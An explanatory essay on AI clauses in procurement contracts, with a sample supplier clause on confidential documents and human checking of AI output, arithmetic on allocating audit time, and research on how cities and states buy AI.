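The fourth step is to specify only what the buyer needs the supplier to do. Australia's model clauses require suppliers to get the agency's written approval before using AI. *The DTA's Model AI Clauses*, a commentary by the law firm Mallesons, points out that this covers even a consultant's background research, and that approving every use separately could delay a large project. Approving a tool once for a type of work is quicker. The clauses also require quality checks on the AI system to ensure accurate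 output. Mallesons thinks suppliers probably can't guarantee accuracy, but they can have someone check the output before delivering it. Keeping detailed records of AI use also costs money, which the supplier may add to its price.

Fifth, the buyer decides which duties pass to the next tier, and the next firm needs only those that fit its part of the job. The Coalition for Government Procurement asked GSA for something similar. It wanted GSA to list specific requirements for AI providers instead of assigning responsibility for their compliance with the entire clause, and it cited the Pentagon's cloud rule as a model. Compliance with a duty that covers everyone in the chain is hard to prove. Australia's clauses ban listed AI systems anywhere in the seller's supply chain, and Mallesons doubts that suppliers currently have an auditable way to show compliance.

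Sixth, the buyer sets aside money and time for checks before sending out the clause. A right to audit achieves little if nobody has time to use it. The buyer should also pay the auditor, since auditors report more honestly when the firm they inspect does not choose and pay them.

The last step is to choose a remedy that the buyer would really use. Ending a contract is often too disruptive, so a supplier may not believe the threat. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*, for agencies that buy AI systems, has termination clauses but also a clause on "cure plans", which requires a seller with a performance problem to plan how to fix it. A buyer of translations can do something even simpler and hold back the next confidential manual until the bureau has fixed the problem.

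### One paragraph, rewritten

HWL Ebsworth's *Rethinking contracts in the AI era* (2026), guidance from an Australian law firm, recommends a term that bars the supplier from using any AI in its services without the customer's written consent and extends the ban to subcontractors. The invented paragraph below imposes the same ban and adds the documents that many buyers want.

> The Supplier shall not use artificial intelligence, or any product containing it, in connection with this Agreement without the Buyer's prior written consent. The Supplier shall use approved AI responsibly, maintain an AI policy and a register of AI tools, certify its compliance annually, and include this paragraph in all subcontracts.

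A version drafted in the seven steps might look like this. It names two harms, leaks and errors.

> 1. **Short path.** If you receive no document that we have marked "Confidential", and AI does none of the tasks in paragraph 3, reply "Neither applies" when you accept the order. You then have no further duties under this clause. If either fact changes, tell us before you continue.
>
> 2. **Leaks.** Put our marked documents, or text from them, only into the AI tools listed on the order. Spam and virus filters do not count as AI tools.
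>
> 3. **Errors.** If AI writes or translates text that you deliver to us, or takes, selects or discards measurements that we rely on, a named person must compare the result with the original text or the raw readings before delivery.
>
> 4. **Other firms.** Before you give anyone a marked document, get them to accept paragraphs 2, 4, 5 and 6. Before you give anyone a task in paragraph 3, get them to accept paragraphs 3 to 6. Tell us who they are. In their contracts, "we" still means the buyer named on this order.
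>
> 5. **Checks.** Once a year we may visit or call for up to two hours, at our expense, to see the tools' settings and speak to the people doing the work.
>
> 6. **Breaches.** Report a breach to us directly within two working days of discovering it. We may hold back marked documents until you have fixed the cause. We may end the order at once if you hide a mistake, but we will not end it over a mistake that you report on time and fix within ten working days.

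The rest of the contract would still determine who pays for a loss, and a lawyer would have to adapt the wording to local law. Paragraph 4 keeps the meaning of "we" the same when a supplier copies the text. Direct reporting is modeled on the Pentagon's cybersecurity clause.

| | Broad paragraph | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|
| Plating shop with no marked drawings and an ordinary gauge | Asks for consent to use its word processor, writes a policy and register, signs every year, and passes all this on to its testing laboratory | Checks how the gauge works and replies "Neither applies" |
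| Plating shop whose gauge uses AI to discard readings | Does the same paperwork and perhaps lists the gauge | Has a named inspector compare the results with the raw readings |
| Translation bureau with a marked manual | Asks for consent or stops using AI, and does the same paperwork | Uses only the listed tool, has a named translator check the text, and binds its freelancers |

The broad paragraph has some use, because it also forbids the translator to paste the manual into a free website, and she may obey the ban if she hears about it. But most of the work it creates for the owner would be paperwork, and the translator can't tell from "use AI responsibly" which website to avoid.

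The rewritten clause easily passes the first two questions but does less well on the third, because a visit would show whether the bureau has the listed tool and whether the translators know the rule, but not what someone did on her own phone. The clause also makes the bureau's work more expensive, because a translator has to check every page. The buyer has new work too, such as marking documents and listing tools, and would get little from the clause if it didn't do that work.

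### Dividing 200 hours among 1,000 suppliers

Suppose a buyer has 1,000 suppliers and 200 hours a year to review their use of AI. If it divides the time equally, each supplier gets 12 minutes, which is enough to file a questionnaire but not to check whether an answer is true.

Now suppose that 50 of the suppliers have high exposure, because they handle confidential documents or let AI affect work the buyer relies on. The buyer spends two minutes on each of the 1,000 suppliers, reading the reply and looking at what the supplier provides. That takes 33 hours 20 minutes and leaves 166 hours 40 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes for each of the 50. In that time a reviewer could compare 40 pages of a translation with the original, or make the two-hour visit and check 16 pages.

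The screen is the weak point. Suppose ten of the 50 wrongly answer "no", perhaps because the owner doesn't know what the staff use, and the two-minute look misses them. The buyer then has 40 "yes" answers and 960 "no" answers. After spending the full 3 hours 20 minutes on each "yes", it has 33 hours 20 minutes left, enough for 40 random checks of "no" answers at 50 minutes each. Even if every check uncovers the truth, these will find an average of 0.4 of the ten (40 × 10 ÷ 960). The chance of finding none is about 65%.

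Finding no errors would therefore prove little. Even if 68 of the 960 answers were wrong, a random check of 40 would miss them all about one time in 20.

The checks are also a poor deterrent. A supplier that lies has a 1 in 24 chance of being checked. If the lie saves it €1,000 a year, a purely calculating owner would tell the truth only if being caught cost more than €24,000, or €48,000 if checks expose only half of lies. A small bureau may not earn that much from the customer in several years, so the threat of losing the customer isn't enough. A higher penalty would mostly frighten owners who answered in good faith, and it couldn't deter mistakes they don't know they are making.

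Choosing which suppliers to check works better. Suppose purchasing records show that 100 of the 960 suppliers do translation, design or testing, and suppose this group gives nine of the ten wrong answers. If the buyer draws its 40 checks from these 100, it will find 3.6 wrong answers on average. Each of the 100 has a 40% chance of being checked, so the fear of losing €2,500 would outweigh a saving of €1,000. However, the supplier that gives the tenth wrong answer is outside the group and will never be checked. A buyer could keep five of the 40 checks for suppliers outside the group, so that every supplier has some chance of being checked.

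### Objections to a narrow clause

Supporters of broad clauses can reply that a buyer doesn't know where AI will turn up. Mallesons recommends that all contracts for goods and services at least require suppliers to notify the agency of AI use, because suppliers may already be using it without the agency's knowledge. A question may also prompt an owner to ask her translators about AI for the first time. This is a good argument for asking every supplier, as the rewritten clause does, but a weaker one for requiring every supplier to keep a register. However, under the rewritten clause the buyer would not hear about a consultant's background research with a chatbot, and some buyers may have good reasons to want to.

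A more serious problem is that a short path gives suppliers a reason to answer falsely. "Neither applies" takes seconds, while a "yes" brings checks and extra work, and a random check would seldom expose a false reply, as the arithmetic above shows. The buyer can make "yes" less of a burden, for example by offering an approved tool and paying for the time a translator needs to check its output. It can also make it safe to answer honestly. One official told Kuehnert and colleagues that a vendor had answered openly because it knew the form "wasn't a 'gotcha'". That is only one anecdote, but it supports the promise in paragraph 6 not to end the order over a mistake that the supplier reports and fixes.

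AI use also changes faster than contracts do, so a list of banned products will soon be out of date. *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* found that some state AI contracts run for a decade or more. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) cites research on how subscriptions, donations and cheap purchases bring AI features into existing systems without triggering a review.

A rule about documents lasts longer, because it applies to whatever tool the translator uses next year. The list of approved tools and the supplier's reply can change with every order. But an approved tool may switch to a different model or change its terms halfway through an order, and the rewritten clause wouldn't address that until the next order. The rule on checking may also become outdated. If tools come to make fewer mistakes than the people checking them, comparing every page will cost more than it is worth,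 and the buyer should switch to checking samples.

### What public buyers can manage

All of this assumes the buyer has some bargaining power and someone to do the checking. Many public buyers have neither, at least when they buy AI itself. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*.

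Cities acquired much of their AI without a process in which they could add a clause. Staff could buy cheap tools with a city payment card, or use free ones, and accept the vendor's terms unchanged. Cities also "piggybacked" on contracts that other governments had negotiated, often without adding their own terms. In some cities, the people responsible for AI could not see what their colleagues had bought.

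When officials did ask questions, vendors often refused to answer and called the information proprietary. Officials sometimes could not interpret the answers they did get. A privacy specialist who asked vendors for a statistical measure of accuracy wondered, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" After signing, several cities struggled to switch off AI features that vendors had added to software the cities already depended on. The vendor of one city's gunshot detection system supplied no performance evaluations, so the city had to invent its own measures.

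The fourth question of the test, about reason and power to respond, explains much of the difference between cities. In one city, a policy made the AI review a condition of purchase, and when a vendor refused to disclose basic performance figures, the official in charge did not buy the product. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead even though vendors had failed to meet the cities' standards.

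The researchers found the seven cities through personal contacts, and large cities were over-represented. Employees of smaller cities more often felt unprepared, so the average American city may be worse off than these seven. Cities would have less difficulty with a supplier that uses little AI. A city may have no influence over a large software company, but it can choose another translation bureau, and its officials don't need to know statistics to ask which tool the translators use.

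Contracts reflect the same lack of capacity. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analysed thousands of state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate, while 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These figures suggest that few agencies had asked for much, though they can't show whether the provisions work, since one enforceable sentence may be worth more than ten pages.

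The federal government has more purchasing power, but the way it usually buys AI limits how it can use that power. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that agencies most commonly buy AI as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms. Tillipman (2026), in an article on the Pentagon's AI contracts, concludes that the government's more consequential failure is that it can't secure adequate transparency, audit rights and safeguards when it buys this way. The government is also losing the people who would use such rights. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, says retirements, buyouts and job cuts have "hollowed out" the acquisition workforce.

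### Governing AI through purchasing

Some researchers nevertheless want buyers to do more to govern AI. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) propose using procurement together with insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence. They reason that a company will reduce a risk if the risk costs it money. For example, after insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings, some owners replaced their roofs to get better rates.

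The value of an AI investment can be expressed as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the average return the firm expects, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the firm dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose a manufacturer expects to save €10,000 by having AI translate its manuals, with a spread of €8,000 and a λ of 0.5. The investment is worth €6,000 (€10,000 − 0.5 × €8,000). If a clause that requires human checking halves the spread and costs €1,500, the value rises to €6,500 (€8,500 − 0.5 × €4,000), so the manufacturer has a reason to insist on the clause.

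The formula also shows where purchasing falls short. As Moreira Tomei and colleagues note, it counts only the firm's own returns unless someone deliberately adds the harm to others. If a mistranslated safety instruction injures a machine operator and the manufacturer never has to pay, the formula leaves out the injury. The paper does not claim that markets can protect society without regulation.

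Kim and Kesari propose that states adopt standard AI clauses, review riskier systems more strictly, and require vendors to supply fact sheets. Reviewing riskier systems more strictly uses scarce staff the same way the two-minute screen does. The evidence for fact sheets is weaker, judging by what vendors wrote in the 39 that Kuehnert and colleagues scored. Requiring them would produce more sheets, but a state would need someone able to reject vague answers.

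A large buyer can also influence firms that never sell to it. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's contract requirements can become "de facto rules" outside the military. This helps if the requirement is good, but suppliers had to check for Anthropic's products because of a designation that two courts have judged differently.

Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls making policy by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". Sanchez-Graells reaches a similar view of Europe, where procurement has become a gatekeeper for the public sector's use of AI because other rules are lacking. He thinks procurement cannot fill that role effectively. Both write mainly about governments buying AI systems. Their criticism applies less to a company that wants to keep its own manuals out of a chatbot, because it bears the loss itself and can send its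 next manual elsewhere.

Some of the city employees told Johnson and colleagues that basic protections, such as openness about how a vendor will use residents' data, should be a legal condition for selling AI, so that cities would not have to negotiate for them. Such a law would help the translation bureau too. If every online tool had to delete customers' text promptly and could not train on it, pasting a chapter into one would do less damage, even at a bureau that had never received an AI clause.
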